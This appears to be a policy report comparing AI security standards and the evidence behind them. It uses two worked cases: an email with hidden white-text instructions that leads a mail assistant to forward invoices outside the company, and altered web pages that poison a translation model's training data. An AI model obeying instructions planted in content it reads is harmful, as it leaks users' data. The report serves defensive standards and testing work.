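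An ordinary mail log wouldn't be enough to explain the incident, because it would show only actions that the assistant is allowed to take. An investigator also needs to know which email the assistant had just read. ETSI requires operators to log "system and user actions", but a company could do that without recording which email led to which action. AgenticRail's *SC 27 Security Evidence Brief* describes a similar gap in ISO/IEC 27090, saying that clause 7 mentions audit logs but sets no rules for their format, timing or integrity. AgenticRail sells a product to fill this gap and wrote the brief before the final text came out, so its account needs checking against the published standard. Still, the brief is right that a company recording only completed actions can't tell whether a safeguard refused a request or never ran.

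The older catalogues barely address the cause of the attack, which is the last row of the table. SI-10 covers checks on whether input is valid, and a sentence about invoices would pass because it is valid English. ETSI's provision 5.2.1-4.1 comes closer because it requires "checks and sanitisation", and ETSI defines sanitisation to include removing malicious content. However, the duty applies "when designing the model" and again when developers revise it, so on a strict reading nobody has to check each email as it arrives.

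Auditors may already be applying the older controls to systems like this one. Few-Wiegratz's *ISO/IEC 27002:2022 Guide* (2026), an article from a compliance software company, reports that auditors now read four existing controls as applying to AI, including those on cloud services (5.23), deleting information (8.10) and monitoring (8.16). An auditor might therefore ask a company about its hosted mail assistant at its next audit, but the text of the controls hasn't changed, and another auditor might not ask.

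The company still lacks tests with hidden instructions, records that connect each action to its source, and a way to make the model ignore outside instructions. An organisation on NIST's moderate baseline has much the same gaps. That baseline does not even include ordinary penetration testing (CA-8), which NIST reserves for high-impact systems.

### A company trains on corrupted web data

In the second example, the translation company fine-tunes its model, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. For this data, it copies thousands of web pages that exist in two languages. Somebody has altered a few of them so that the warning "do not take with alcohol" appears beside a translation without the "not". The new model does well in the company's usual tests, and months later a customer finds the error in a medicine leaflet.

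| Measure | ISO/IEC 27002 | ISO/IEC 27090 | NIST | EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 | Old or new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the supplier of the original model | 5.19 to 5.21 | Clause 5 | SR-6, SR-11 | 5.1.2-4, 5.2.3-3 | 10.2.1 | Reused |
| Limit who can edit the training data | 8.3, 8.31 | Clause 5 | AC-6 | 5.2.1-4, 5.2.2-3 | 10.1.1 | Reused |
| Record where and when each page was copied | 5.9 is the closest | Clause 7 | SR-4 | 5.2.4-2, 5.2.4-2.1 | 10.1 | Adapted |
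| Look for suspicious text before training | None | Clause 7 | SI-10 | 5.2.1-4.1 | 10.1.1, 10.1.2 | Adapted |
| Keep earlier versions of the data and model | 8.9, 8.13 | Clause 5 | CM-2 | 5.2.1-2, 5.2.1-3.1 | 10.1.4 | Adapted |
| Watch for odd translations in use | 8.16 | Clause 7 | SI-4(2) | 5.4.2-2, 5.4.2-4 | 10.1.2 | Adapted |
| Test for behaviour that an attacker planted | 8.29 is the closest | Clause 7 | SA-11(2) | 5.2.5-1 | 11.4 | New |
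| Undo what the model learned from the bad pages | None | Clause 7 | SI-2 is the closest | 5.4.1-1 | 10.1.4 | New |

Existing controls help less here than with the mail assistant. Access control is meant to keep attackers away from the company's data, but this attacker never touched the company's systems because the company copied the bad pages itself. Supplier checks let the company question the firm that made the original model and put security terms in the contract, but it has no contract with the owners of thousands of websites.

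One of ETSI's stricter provisions also does not cover this case. Provision 5.2.2-3 allows training data only in the development and training environments, unless it comes from public sources. The exception makes sense for secrecy, but public web pages are also the data that strangers can most easily alter, so they need protection against tampering.

Provenance records provide some of it. Once the customer reports the error, the company can look up which sites contained the altered warning and which versions of the model were trained on them. SR-4 in SP 800-53 already covers the provenance of system components and their data, and NIST lists it as a candidate for the predictive AI overlay. But SR-4 is not in the moderate baseline, so an agency could implement the whole baseline and keep no such records. Control 5.9 in ISO/IEC 27002 covers listing assets, but a list with one entry for "web training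 data" wouldn't help anyone find the altered pages.

Keeping old versions is an easier change. For CM-2, the baseline configuration control, NIST adds data pipelines and model files to what an organisation should track. ETSI requires version control for AI assets and an audit trail covering models, datasets and prompts. With these in place, the company can return to the previous model while it looks for the bad pages.

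Testing is harder, because if 20 sentences out of a million are wrong, the model's average score will hardly move. Bezombes and colleagues expected general metrics to miss narrow attacks like this. The company would have to test medical warnings separately, which means guessing in advance what an attacker might target. CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) is the only one of the five texts with a separate heading for such tests, "Poisoning resistance testing".

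NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) has one advantage over the newer documents, which is that it covers human error and natural disasters as well as hostile attacks. A web designer could easily have left out the "not" by mistake, and the company needs to find and fix the error either way.

### Agreement and precision

The documents agree most closely on limited permissions, logging and supplier checks, probably because all three are old ideas and committees could borrow wording that security staff already understood.

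The level of detail varies a great deal, and no publisher is the most precise on every subject.

| Subject | Most precise text | What the other documents leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | NIST's draft discussion of AC-6: separate identities for training, live use and monitoring | ETSI requires only the permissions a system needs, and a risk assessment of them |
| Logging | None stands out | What to record about the text that prompted an action |
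| Supplier checks | ETSI: rerun evaluations on any released model before using it | ISO/IEC 27002 covers contracts and reviews, with no tests of a model |
| Origin of data | ETSI: web address, date and time, as a recommendation | NIST has not yet adapted SR-4 to training data |
| Tests for poisoning | prEN 18282, which has a separate subclause | ETSI requires a security test without saying which attacks to include |

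A company can combine the most precise provisions without following any document in full. For instance, a manager with an ISO/IEC 27001 programme could take the separate identities from NIST and the data records from ETSI, and add both to the Statement of Applicability as the company's own controls. This would take less work than going through all five documents, although the company couldn't claim conformity with EN 304 223 based on two provisions.

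None of the five gives a pass mark for either attack. For the mail assistant, a pass mark might be that it sends nothing to an outside address when given 500 test emails with hidden instructions. For the translation model, it might be the share of altered sentences that screening has to find. NIST leaves each organisation to set the alert thresholds in SI-4(2) and the quality metrics in SA-15(1). CEN-CENELEC warn that their draft "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks", and probably leave the numbers to providers.

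A buyer can avoid part of this problem by testing the surrounding system instead of the model. A tester can find out in a minute whether the assistant's account can send mail outside the company. A tester can also pick 50 sentences from the training data and ask the translation company for the address and date of each. Both tests have a clear answer because they don't depend on how a model responds to unfamiliar input. A contract based on such tests would be easier to enforce than one that requires a model to be "robust", but passing them would not show that the model can recognise a hidden instruction or that its training data is clean.

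### Why coverage percentages mislead

The single figure managers often want for how much their existing programme covers depends on whether adapted controls count. Of the 16 measures in the two tables above, five are reused unchanged, eight are adapted and three are new. Older standards therefore cover 81% of the measures if adapted controls are included, and 31% if they are not.

Both figures depend on how the measures are labeled, and another author might label them differently. Screening web pages for planted text could, for example, count as a new measure because ordinary input checks were never meant for it. The percentages also give every measure the same weight. Preventing the model from following instructions in outside text counts for only one sixteenth of the total, even though the first attack depends on the model following them.

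Published percentages can be even less reliable. *Cross-Framework Mapping*, published by the compliance company TheArtOfService, says that ISO/IEC 27001 covers 62% of OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language model applications. The figure comes from matching five of eight entries, but OWASP's list has ten. The same page reports zero gaps in one place and three in another.

A second *Cross-Framework Mapping* from TheArtOfService compares the same two documents in the other direction and gives a figure of 9%, because only nine of the 95 ISO/IEC 27001 controls it analysed (the standard has 93) match anything on OWASP's list. The figure is low mostly because the standard also covers matters such as locked doors and staff contracts, so it doesn't show that ISO/IEC 27001 is bad at protecting language models. Anyone who quotes a coverage figure should therefore say which document is the starting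 point.

The individual matches matter more than the total. TheArtOfService combines prompt injection with the leakage of system prompts and matches the pair to, among other things, control 5.17 on passwords and other secrets. That control helps against leakage because a company that keeps passwords out of its system prompts exposes less if they leak. The match counts towards the 62% even though the control does nothing against prompt injections such as instructions hidden in white text in an email.

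A better study would have several people label the measures independently and report how often they disagreed. It would then try the attacks on systems with only the older controls. Until someone does this, a list of the missing measures is more useful to a security manager than any percentage.

### One attack with several names

Conflicting terms make comparison harder, because each publisher would file the two examples differently.

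| Source | Hidden instruction in an email | Altered web page in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Bezombes and colleagues | No entry; evasion is the closest | Poisoning |
| ETSI | Adversarial attack | Data poisoning, as a type of adversarial attack |
| CEN-CENELEC | Indirect prompt injection, and arguably data poisoning | Data poisoning |
| ISO27001security, on ISO/IEC 27090 | Prompt injection, and arguably evasion | Poisoning, and arguably evasion |

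The overlaps come from the definitions. ETSI limits data poisoning to training datasets, while CEN-CENELEC's wider definition could cover an email. ISO27001security describes evasion in ISO/IEC 27090 as misleading a model with "carefully-crafted training or prompt inputs", which is broad enough to cover both examples.

Suppose a supplier states that it has tested its mail assistant against data poisoning. If it uses ETSI's definition, it may have examined only the training data. A customer who has read prEN 18282 might assume that the tests also covered hostile emails, and neither side would notice the misunderstanding until an attack succeeded. A contract should therefore describe the attack in a sentence as well as name it.

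The older vocabulary can also mislead readers. Bezombes and colleagues hoped that the term "data manipulation" would connect poisoning to existing quality standards. CEN-CENELEC tries to make such a connection in a note citing ISO/IEC 19761, but that standard is for measuring the size of software. It uses "data manipulation" to mean almost any processing of data, such as adding up a column of figures, so a reader who follows the reference will learn nothing about attacks.

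NIST's attack taxonomy is the best candidate for a shared vocabulary. Vassilev and colleagues intend it as a common language for other standards, but its attack numbers will help only if other publishers adopt them.

### Duplicated work and published mappings

A company that sells its mail assistant to a US agency, a British hospital and a German bank may have to explain the same safeguards three times, but it can reuse much of the evidence. For example, one test showing that the assistant's account can't send mail to outsiders would support a claim about control 8.3 in ISO/IEC 27002, AC-6 in SP 800-53 and provision 5.1.2-6 in EN 304 223. Most of the duplicated work is finding the matching provisions and rewriting the explanation for each reader.

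Published mappings are meant to save that work. The simplest kind lists pairs of related provisions, which leaves the reader to guess how closely they match. NIST IR 8477, a guide to comparing standards, sets out a stricter method based on set theory:

1. The author chooses a focal document and a reference document to compare it with.
2. For each provision in the focal document, the author looks for related provisions in the reference document.
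3. The author records the relationship. The two may be equal, one may be a subset of the other, they may partly overlap, or they may have nothing in common.
4. The author states the basis for the comparison: the wording, the meaning or the result each provision achieves.
5. The author can add a score for the strength of the relationship.

The direction in step 3 is useful because a plain list of pairs would not show that the ETSI provision is narrower. ETSI's 5.1.2-6 covers the permissions of AI systems, while control 8.3 covers access to information in general. A company that has restricted its assistant's permissions has therefore not shown that it restricts everyone else's.

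Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) ISO 27002:2022* (2026) applies the method to ISO/IEC 27002 and a private catalogue of controls. It records cases where the catalogue has no matching control, which makes it more trustworthy than a mapping that finds a match for every control. But readers can't easily check the matches. ISO and IEC sell their standards and protect the copyright, so free mappings have to leave out the text of the ISO/IEC controls. The 2025 version from Secure Controls Framework has a note to buy the standard in place of that text.

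If the owner of a catalogue like this maps ten standards to it, users can relate any two of them through the catalogue, without 45 separate mappings. These indirect links are reliable only when they are built from equal or subset relationships. With partial overlaps, an ISO/IEC control on supplier contracts might be linked to a broad catalogue control on outside companies, and that control to ETSI's requirement to rerun evaluations on a released model. Signing a contract and testing a model are different tasks, but a company that had done one could wrongly claim the other.

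Official mappings have the same difficulty. ISO/IEC's *Guidance on using ISO and IEC standards in a cybersecurity framework* (2026) and NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) both use functions such as "protect" and "detect", so a company could in principle go from an ISO/IEC 27002 control to a function and from there to NIST's advice on AI. But "protect" covers everything from passwords to backups, so the company would end up with a large amount of advice rather than a particular measure. NIST may still change the profile.

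Links between controls and attacks are easy to miss, even in NIST's own outline. Its discussion of SI-4(2) says that automated monitoring should identify poisoning and evasion, but the list of relevant attacks underneath contains only model theft. Someone who searched the outline for poisoning's attack number would not find this control.

For a company with several customers, starting from its own tests is more reliable. It can keep one record for each test of the mail assistant, note which provisions the result supports, and check the wording of each provision when a new edition appears. Published mappings are a good source of candidate provisions.

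## What evidence the recommendations rest on

A test showing that the mail assistant's account can't send messages outside the company is good evidence that the company has adopted this restriction and that it works, because the account then can't forward an invoice to an outsider. Most measures, though, need separate evidence of adoption and effectiveness. Suppose the translation company limits each customer to 10,000 sentences a day to stop a rival from copying its model. An assessor can confirm in minutes that the limit is in place, but whether it protects the model depends on how many translations a rival needs and how many accounts the rival can open. If 50,000 sentences are enough, a rival with one account can collect them in five days.

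Conformity assessment mostly collects evidence that organisations have adopted a measure. Evidence that the measure is effective has to come from experiments, incident records or sound reasoning about how it works, and ideally a committee has this evidence before making the measure mandatory. Standards often require the first kind of evidence without citing the second. For example, ETSI requires organisations to include AI in their security training and to tailor the training to each person's role. An attendance register would help to prove that staff were trained, but proving that the training works would require comparing trained and untrained staff, perhaps by counting how many in each group approve a false payment proposed by a hijacked assistant. ETSI lists nine documents under the principle that includes this requirement, and none is a study of security training.

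Evidence that an attack is possible doesn't show which defences against it work. The UK government's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* combined two literature reviews with interviews to map vulnerabilities across the life cycle of AI systems. A map like this gives a committee good reason to address data poisoning, but the committee needs other evidence to choose the measures.

### Four reviews of the evidence

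British government departments have commissioned four reviews that help show what evidence the recommendations rest on. *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI* (Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2024), written for Queen's University Belfast, surveys a decade of publications. *Cyber Security for AI Recommendations* (Garraghan, 2024) collects the measures that companies, agencies and academics recommend.

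The other two reviews date from 2026. Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research* summarises a search for gaps in the peer-reviewed literature. *A study of cybersecurity literature on open-source software and AI*, by Vasudevan, Piazza and colleagues for the University of Greenwich, reviews academic studies and "grey" literature, which includes standards and official guidance.

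| Review | Literature covered | Searched or screened | Analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martinez del Rincon and colleagues | 2013 to December 2023 | About 18,000 publications | 415 documents, 41 of them from standards organisations |
| Garraghan | Mainly January 2020 to 12 January 2024 | No total given | 67 publications with 45 recommendations |
| Lancaster University | Since 2020 | More than 9,100 sources identified | Themes and gaps across those sources |
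| Vasudevan and colleagues | 2020 to 2026 | 14,561 academic records | 43 academic studies and 172 grey-literature records |

The large search totals are a poor guide to how much evidence exists. The Greenwich team kept about one academic record in 340, but a broad keyword search always returns a lot of irrelevant material. The three totals also can't be added together, because the search periods overlap and the same paper may appear in several searches.

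### Tests without advice, and advice without tests

Martinez del Rincon and colleagues call a study empirical if it relies on measurement. Typically, researchers choose some attacks, decide what the attacker knows, and run the attacks against a model. They then add a defence and run the attacks again. For the spam filter, they would measure how much junk mail gets through after a burst of false "not spam" reports, with and without the defence. Non-empirical work relies on sources such as current events, literature reviews and expert panels.

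Of the 415 documents, 323 were academic papers, and 91% of these involved at least one academic institution. Most tested their methods in a laboratory, often giving the attacker advantages that real attackers lack. Among papers on attacks, 60% used "white-box" attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's design and parameters, and 25% let the attacker interfere easily with training. Most academic research dealt only with image recognition, because attacks on images are simple to generate. The Belfast team found no evaluation of a defence "in the wild", though a handful of studies used simulators or realistic testbeds.

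Tests that assume an unrealistically strong attacker exaggerate the danger of an attack, but they can still be a good way to judge a defence, because one that holds against someone who knows everything about a model should also hold against someone who knows less. A more serious problem is that the results may not apply elsewhere. A defence that protects an image classifier on a public dataset may do nothing for a language model that reads email. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues predict that most existing defences will do worse once millions of people can use the models. That is plausible, since so many users will try things that no researcher thought of, but the team had no field data to test this.

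The defences with the strongest evidence were also the hardest to use. A certifiable defence comes with a mathematical proof that attacks up to a stated strength will not change the model's answer. In the literature to 2023, these defences made models less accurate in normal use and lengthened training by several orders of magnitude, even for small models. Adversarial training, in which developers add hostile examples to the training data, was much more common but came with no proof. If a standards committee had required proof, few companies could have afforded to comply.

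Very few of the academic papers contained specific guidance for developers. The 41 documents from standards organisations contained plenty, but Martinez del Rincon and colleagues describe the method behind them as qualitative and non-empirical. They add that most of these documents concentrated on the design of AI systems and few covered development, deployment or monitoring. ETSI has since written provisions for every phase, though 57 of the 72 provisions concern design and development.

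The Belfast review's verdict on standards warrants some caution. The tables in that part of the review name 35 documents, of which nine were unpublished at the time, including ISO/IEC 27090. One document is about how people perceive the security of smart homes, and a report on the traceability of AI models appears twice, once as a publication and once as an early draft. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues do not classify the standards one by one, so readers can't check how they judged each one. The review's search also ended two years before ETSI adopted EN 304 223, and its keywords included poisoning and membership inference but not prompt injection. The review is therefore a weak guide to the evidence on systems like the mail assistant.

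A standards body can write good guidance without running its own experiments, provided that other people's results exist and it uses them. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues recommended that researchers test the proposed frameworks empirically and that standards bodies keep updating them as research improves.

### Remedies proposed after attacks

Garraghan, chief executive of the AI security company Mindgard and a professor at Lancaster University, looked for results closer to ordinary use. Of the 45 recommendations he collected, 27 are technical, such as limiting queries, and 18 are general, such as training staff. He accepted a technical recommendation if it came from a documented case in a working product, from a laboratory demonstration, or only from an expert's opinion that it might help.

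He also examined 23 reported vulnerabilities in AI systems already in use. Fewer than 30% were actual security incidents, and the rest were demonstrations, for example by red teams. In one incident, fraudsters in China took $77 million by buying photographs of people's faces, turning them into video, and using a virtual camera to fool the face recognition in a local tax system.

The evidence about remedies was much thinner than the evidence about attacks:

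- In 7% of cases, someone had tested how well a remedy worked.
- In 26%, the remedy was inferred from academic work on similar models.
- In 27%, the report offered a remedy without supporting evidence.
- In 40%, the report gave no remedy.

These proportions are rough, because Garraghan does not state the total they are based on and they don't fit 23 cases exactly. He identifies two cases where someone examined a remedy on a working system. One remedy was detecting hostile inputs designed to get malware past a detection model. The other, which followed an incident at the machine learning library PyTorch, was making sure that the right software dependencies were installed. Only the first is specific to AI, since checking dependencies is ordinary software security.

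Garraghan assumes that the organisations behind the missing 40% probably did something about the problem but did not publish what they did. If so, companies hold useful evidence that standards committees can't use. His company stands to gain if readers conclude that AI systems need more security work, but Martinez del Rincon and colleagues, who work at a university, also found a shortage of evidence from real use.

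Counting the documents that recommend a measure is a poor substitute for testing it. Garraghan found that the technical advice from OWASP, MITRE, NIST, Google and the UK's NCSC overlapped considerably, and that they cited one another in several cases. If OWASP takes a measure from MITRE and an agency then cites both, three documents recommend the measure based on a single judgement.

Counting the sources that mention a measure can make it look better supported than it is, as happens with model distillation. In this technique, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, hoping that slight changes to an input will then have less effect. Garraghan lists four sources for the measure, including OWASP, but he also cites a 2016 paper called *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. Some of the four sources may mention distillation's weaknesses too, but a count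 of mentions would not show that.

On model theft, Garraghan says that OWASP and MITRE refer readers to general controls, which include at least 16 recommendations on governance and limiting data. He points out that some technical measures, such as encryption, can't stop a rival from copying a model through its outputs. A translation service, for example, has to give customers readable translations, and those are what a rival needs to make the copy. Encryption would still protect the model file against theft from a server, so a company could adopt it, pass an assessment and still have its model copied this way.

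Guidance can also omit relevant evidence. More than 40% of the published attacks that Garraghan studied used publicly available information about models or public data endpoints. An attacker can, for instance, practise an attack on a free model and then try it on a similar commercial one. Garraghan could not find this problem described in the AI security frameworks he checked, and ETSI has no provision on how much developers should publish about their models. Outside researchers need information to find faults, which is a good reason not to require secrecy, but a committee that knew the figure would at least have to weigh that need against the risk of attacks.

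### An audit of ETSI's references

Garraghan left out documents from standards bodies because many were unfinished and most were behind paywalls. EN 304 223 is finished and free, so anyone can check what it cites. The table sorts the standard's 25 informative references by type and shows how often ETSI lists each type under a principle.

| Type | References | Times listed under a principle |
|---|---|---|
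| Standards and other documents from standards bodies | 4 | 1 |
| Guidance from governments and agencies | 11 | 34 |
| Company frameworks and tools | 6 | 22 |
| Open communities and non-profit catalogues (OWASP and MITRE) | 2 | 15 |
| Research | 1 | 1 |
| Law (the EU AI Act) | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 73 |

Some of these labels are debatable, such as counting a framework from the World Economic Forum and IBM as a company document and a G7 code of conduct as government guidance. But none of the entries, however labelled, is a paper reporting an experiment on a defence. The only research entry is the website of ELSA, a European network on secure and safe AI, and ETSI does not cite a particular study from it.

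NIST's attack taxonomy comes closest to guiding readers to the research. ETSI lists it only once, under the principle on threats and risks, although developers would need it most under the principle on testing, when choosing which attacks to run.

A few of ETSI's references only weakly support the principles they accompany. For security updates, ETSI cites only a 2020 consultation draft on auditing AI from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. ETSI also lists both the 2022 second draft of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the final version that replaced it.

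Judging by publisher and title or date, about 17 of the 25 entries match sources that Garraghan used. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because DSIT commissioned his review and also wrote the provisions that ETSI adopted. He had inferred that many technical recommendations in the major frameworks rested only on laboratory work. ETSI lists many of those frameworks but none of the academic papers in his review. It also omits both of the 2024 reviews, so a reader of the standard would not learn how thin they found the evidence.

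The audit can't rule out that a committee had good evidence and didn't cite it, because informative references are there to help readers, not to prove that the provisions work. But an engineer who doubts that a requirement is worth the money still has no reference to a test of it.

ISO/IEC 27090 is better in this respect because its bibliography includes research papers, and NIST's taxonomy goes further by discussing where particular defences fail. But if most of the cited papers tested image classifiers in a laboratory, the same doubts about real use remain. A paper may also support the description of an attack but not the recommended defence. For example, an experiment that poisons a model does not show that giving the training pipeline its own identity, as NIST suggests, makes poisoning less likely.

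### Requirements where research is thin

In a 2026 review, Lancaster University names five areas that need more research. ETSI already has at least one mandatory ("shall") provision in each.

| Gap named by Lancaster | A related requirement in EN 304 223 | Documents ETSI lists under that principle |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to guarantee or verify the integrity of data | Apply checks and sanitisation to data and inputs (5.2.1-4.1) | 8 |
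| Security of the infrastructure behind generative AI and agents | Grant an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems (5.1.2-6) | 12 |
| Users who rely on false or malicious output | Explain the system's limitations and possible failures to users (5.3.1-2.1) | None |
| Origin of data and of other people's models | Justify in writing the use of a poorly documented model (5.2.3-2) | 4 |
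| Disposal of models | Securely delete data and configuration details (5.5.1-2) | None |

These requirements may be right despite the shortage of research. Researchers may neglect a subject because it is unfashionable or because the basic answer is obvious. Limiting an agent's permissions is sensible even if no one has published a trial of it. The shortage matters more for the data integrity requirement, because a developer has to decide which checks to run, and Lancaster found that methods for verifying large amounts of training data are missing.

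Principle 13, on disposal, contains two requirements and cites nothing. DSIT added it after the consultation and gave three reasons: respondents' comments, the UK's support for an international declaration that includes end of life in the AI life cycle, and a wish to align with other countries' work. These reasons support covering disposal, but they aren't evidence for any particular way of disposing of a model.

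Conventional security provides some of that evidence, since a company that deletes data it no longer needs has less for an attacker to steal. Disposal is harder once other organisations have copies of the model. If the translation company wipes its old model from its servers but a partner still runs a version adapted from it, that version may contain the same hidden fault or reveal the same confidential sentences from the training data. ETSI claims that disposing of assets when ownership changes will stop security problems from passing between systems, but it gives no source for this and does not address copies that other organisations have already adapted.

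Models that anyone can download make this more common. Vasudevan and colleagues found significant gaps in the evidence on open-source AI, particularly on "upstream governance", broadly how the people running a project decide what goes into it. For a company that downloads a free image classifier, it matters who can change the model's files and whether anyone reviews the changes. ETSI acknowledges that some of its provisions for developers apply less well to open-source models. A volunteer who posts a model online may have no contract with its users and no way to tell them about a problem.

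The Greenwich team also analysed GitHub and Hugging Face, two platforms where developers share code and models. Unlike official guidance, data from such platforms can show what projects do. If the data showed that half of all projects reviewed every change, that would be evidence of adoption, but not of whether review prevents tampering. Testing that would require comparing what happened to projects with and without review.

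Standards specialists knew of the general problem before most of these documents existed. According to *ENISA identifies gaps in approaches to the cybersecurity of AI* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2023), ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, recommended encouraging research where the state of the technology limits standardisation. It also wanted AI committees to work with cyber security committees so that standards on data quality would take account of attacks.

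### What the UK consultation established

The provisions in EN 304 223 also rest on a consultation, which drew 123 responses to DSIT between May and August 2024. Of the 116 respondents who answered the main question, 80% agreed with the government's approach, 11% disagreed and 9% did not know. Between 83% and 90% supported each of the 12 draft principles.

The 80% figure measures support for the policy proposed in DSIT's *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI*, a voluntary code that the government would then take to a standards body. Respondents could reasonably support that plan without knowing whether each provision would stop an attack.

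DSIT came closer to asking about effectiveness when it asked whether the draft gave organisations enough detail to support an increase in the security of AI. Of the 107 who answered, 45% said yes, 32% said no and 23% did not know. DSIT's response wrongly describes the 45% as a majority and gives this support as one reason for not adding more detailed provisions. However, DSIT did commission the implementation guide to supply some of the detail.

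Fewer people gave written comments, between 27 and 65 on each question. DSIT called a theme "frequently cited" if at least 15% of respondents to a question raised it, which could mean about five people on the questions with the fewest comments.

These comments nevertheless affected how binding the provisions are. They led DSIT to change the duties on releasing hashes and restoring a known good state, and to turn a "should" into a "shall" for the guidance operators give to users. The changes may well be right, but they rest on what respondents thought reasonable. The record of the changes is also not entirely reliable, because DSIT says it also made the provision on continuous monitoring a "shall", but the corresponding provision in ETSI's standard, 5.1.3-4, uses "should".

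The evidence on costs was also weak. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about the requirements' implications, 62% expected financial or other effects, but very few gave figures. DSIT responded that it believed the impact of a successful attack would outweigh the cost of good security. To check that for a particular measure, a company would need to know what the measure costs, how likely the attack is, how much damage it would do, and how far the measure reduces the risk. The consultation could have provided the costs but mostly did not, and the reduction in risk has to be measured by tests.

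Practitioners noticed problems that an experiment would not have revealed. Some warned that "data controller" already has a meaning in data protection law, so DSIT changed the term to "data custodian". Others pointed out that red teaming had no agreed international framework. Several sent examples of attacks that exploited weaknesses in AI systems, and DSIT says it found these examples very helpful.

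The formal votes on ISO and European standards have similar strengths. Committee members who have run secure systems for years are likely to spot a requirement that is impossible to follow or conflicts with another standard, but less likely to spot one that is easy to follow and has no effect, because nothing in their daily work would alert them to it.

### When experience is enough

Standards bodies can reasonably defend publishing guidance without trials. Much of what protects other software also protects AI, as ENISA has argued, and security teams have decades of experience with limited permissions, backups and supplier checks. They also understand why these measures work, which is often more useful than a trial. For example, they can tell without an experiment that an assistant with no access to invoices can't leak them.

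This defence is strongest for five of the 16 measures against the hidden email instruction and the corrupted web pages, because those five are older controls that apply unchanged. It is weaker for the eight that need adapting. Long experience with mail logs, for instance, doesn't establish what must be logged to explain why a model acted as it did. No comparable experience exists for the three new measures, which include keeping a model from obeying outside text, so evidence for them has to come from tests on models.

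Waiting for better evidence would also have delayed guidance while criminals were already fooling face recognition systems. In 2024 the Belfast team found no evaluation of a defence in real use, so a committee that insisted on one would have had nothing to publish. Such evaluations are hard to arrange because attackers change their methods once a defence becomes common, serious incidents are too rare for easy comparison, and companies prefer not to describe their own failures.

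The evidence a committee needs should depend on what it is asking for. Recording the address and date of each scraped page costs little and does little harm if it proves useless, so expert judgement is enough. Screening every request with a second model costs money each time a customer uses the service and may block legitimate requests, so a committee should want measurements before requiring it. Measurements matter even more for prEN 18282, because a provider that follows a cited standard gains a legal presumption in its favour, even if it has set its own threshold for passing a test.

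Even when guidance is urgent, standards bodies should make clear which provisions rest on tests and which on opinion. They could mark each measure with its basis, using the three grounds that Garraghan applied: use in a working system, a laboratory demonstration or expert judgement. MITRE already labels attacks in a similar way. If standards bodies did the same, a company with a limited budget could start with the best-supported measures, and researchers would know which ones to test next.

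Some of those tests could be done without waiting for real attacks. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues suggest industrial testbeds, red teaming and digital twins (simulated copies of real systems). A hospital could set up a copy of its appointments chatbot with invented patient records, let testers attack it with instructions hidden in referral letters, and repeat the attacks after adding a safeguard. The result would apply only to that chatbot and the attacks the testers thought of, but it would measure the safeguard's effect without putting patient data at risk.

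## Whether the standards are used and the recommended measures work

For DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), researchers questioned 50 companies that sell AI security in the UK between November 2025 and January 2026. Of the 50, 92% knew the UK Code of Practice and 86% knew the European standard that ETSI developed from it. Before mentioning either document, the researchers also asked which guidelines the companies used when creating or selling services. Half named the Code and 48% named the standard.

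The sample of 50 companies covers about 45% of the known market, which is a lot for a survey, but each answer still moves a percentage by two points. Slightly under half the companies knew either document in detail, and far fewer referred to them when dealing with clients (16% for the Code and 14% for the standard). Companies that knew the documents expected them to have a moderate influence, rating it 6.1 out of 10 on average. Some providers gave high scores because the documents confirmed what they already did, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that anything will change.

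ETSI adopted EN 304 223 12 days after the survey opened, so some respondents who said they knew the standard were probably thinking of the nearly identical Technical Specification.

The survey can't show whether the documents make anyone more secure. The respondents sell security, so they have a commercial reason to follow government guidance. The researchers did not measure attacks on the respondents' customers, and they warn that companies may give flattering answers when the government is the client.

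The prices don't clearly support DSIT's conclusion that cost is unlikely to be a significant barrier for smaller organisations. The companies estimated that 35% of their AI security services are free to customers and 37% cost £50,000 or more a year. A five-person start-up could use the free services, but it would need to know whether they include the work it can't do itself, such as testing a model with hostile inputs.

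### Organisations that use AI

Security practices for AI are much less common among ordinary businesses. DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covered 2,112 businesses, of which 31% were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of those, 24% had security practices to manage the risks of AI, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to.

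The group includes businesses that were only considering AI and had nothing to secure yet, so the share among actual users is probably higher than 24%. It could be at most about 35%, which assumes that every business with such practices was already using AI.

In DSIT's earlier *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), 47% of businesses using AI had no specific security practices for it and 13% were unsure, which leaves 40% that had some. This apparently better result is not evidence that practice has since got worse, because the 2024 researchers chose particular sectors, deliberately included more medium and large businesses, and did not weight the results to match the business population.

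Senior executives and specialists report faster progress. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the share of organisations with a process for assessing the security of AI tools before using them rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. The survey had 804 respondents in 92 countries, according to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*. They included company executives, academics and public-sector security leaders, so the results are weak evidence about typical small firms. A process can also be no more than a short supplier questionnaire, and 24% of the organisations assessed a tool only once.

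These surveys measure interest in AI security rather than use of a particular standard. DSIT and the Home Office report that 22% of businesses had heard of the UK's code for software security, but their summary gives no figure for the AI Code. It would be harder still to count the organisations that conform to EN 304 223 without an agreed way to check them. In a parliamentary answer, the UK government said it was still working on the assessment document, TS 104 216. It also said it had run pilot training workshops and was using the breaches survey to decide whether organisations needed more guidance.

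Most organisations seem to start with the security they already have, as NIST and ENISA recommend. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) discusses a survey of over 300 security professionals. They most often protected AI with general-purpose tools and processes, followed by features built into AI and cloud services, then controls they had built themselves. Specialised AI security products came last. Zeltser was surprised that organisations started with existing security, given how many companies sell products for defending AI.

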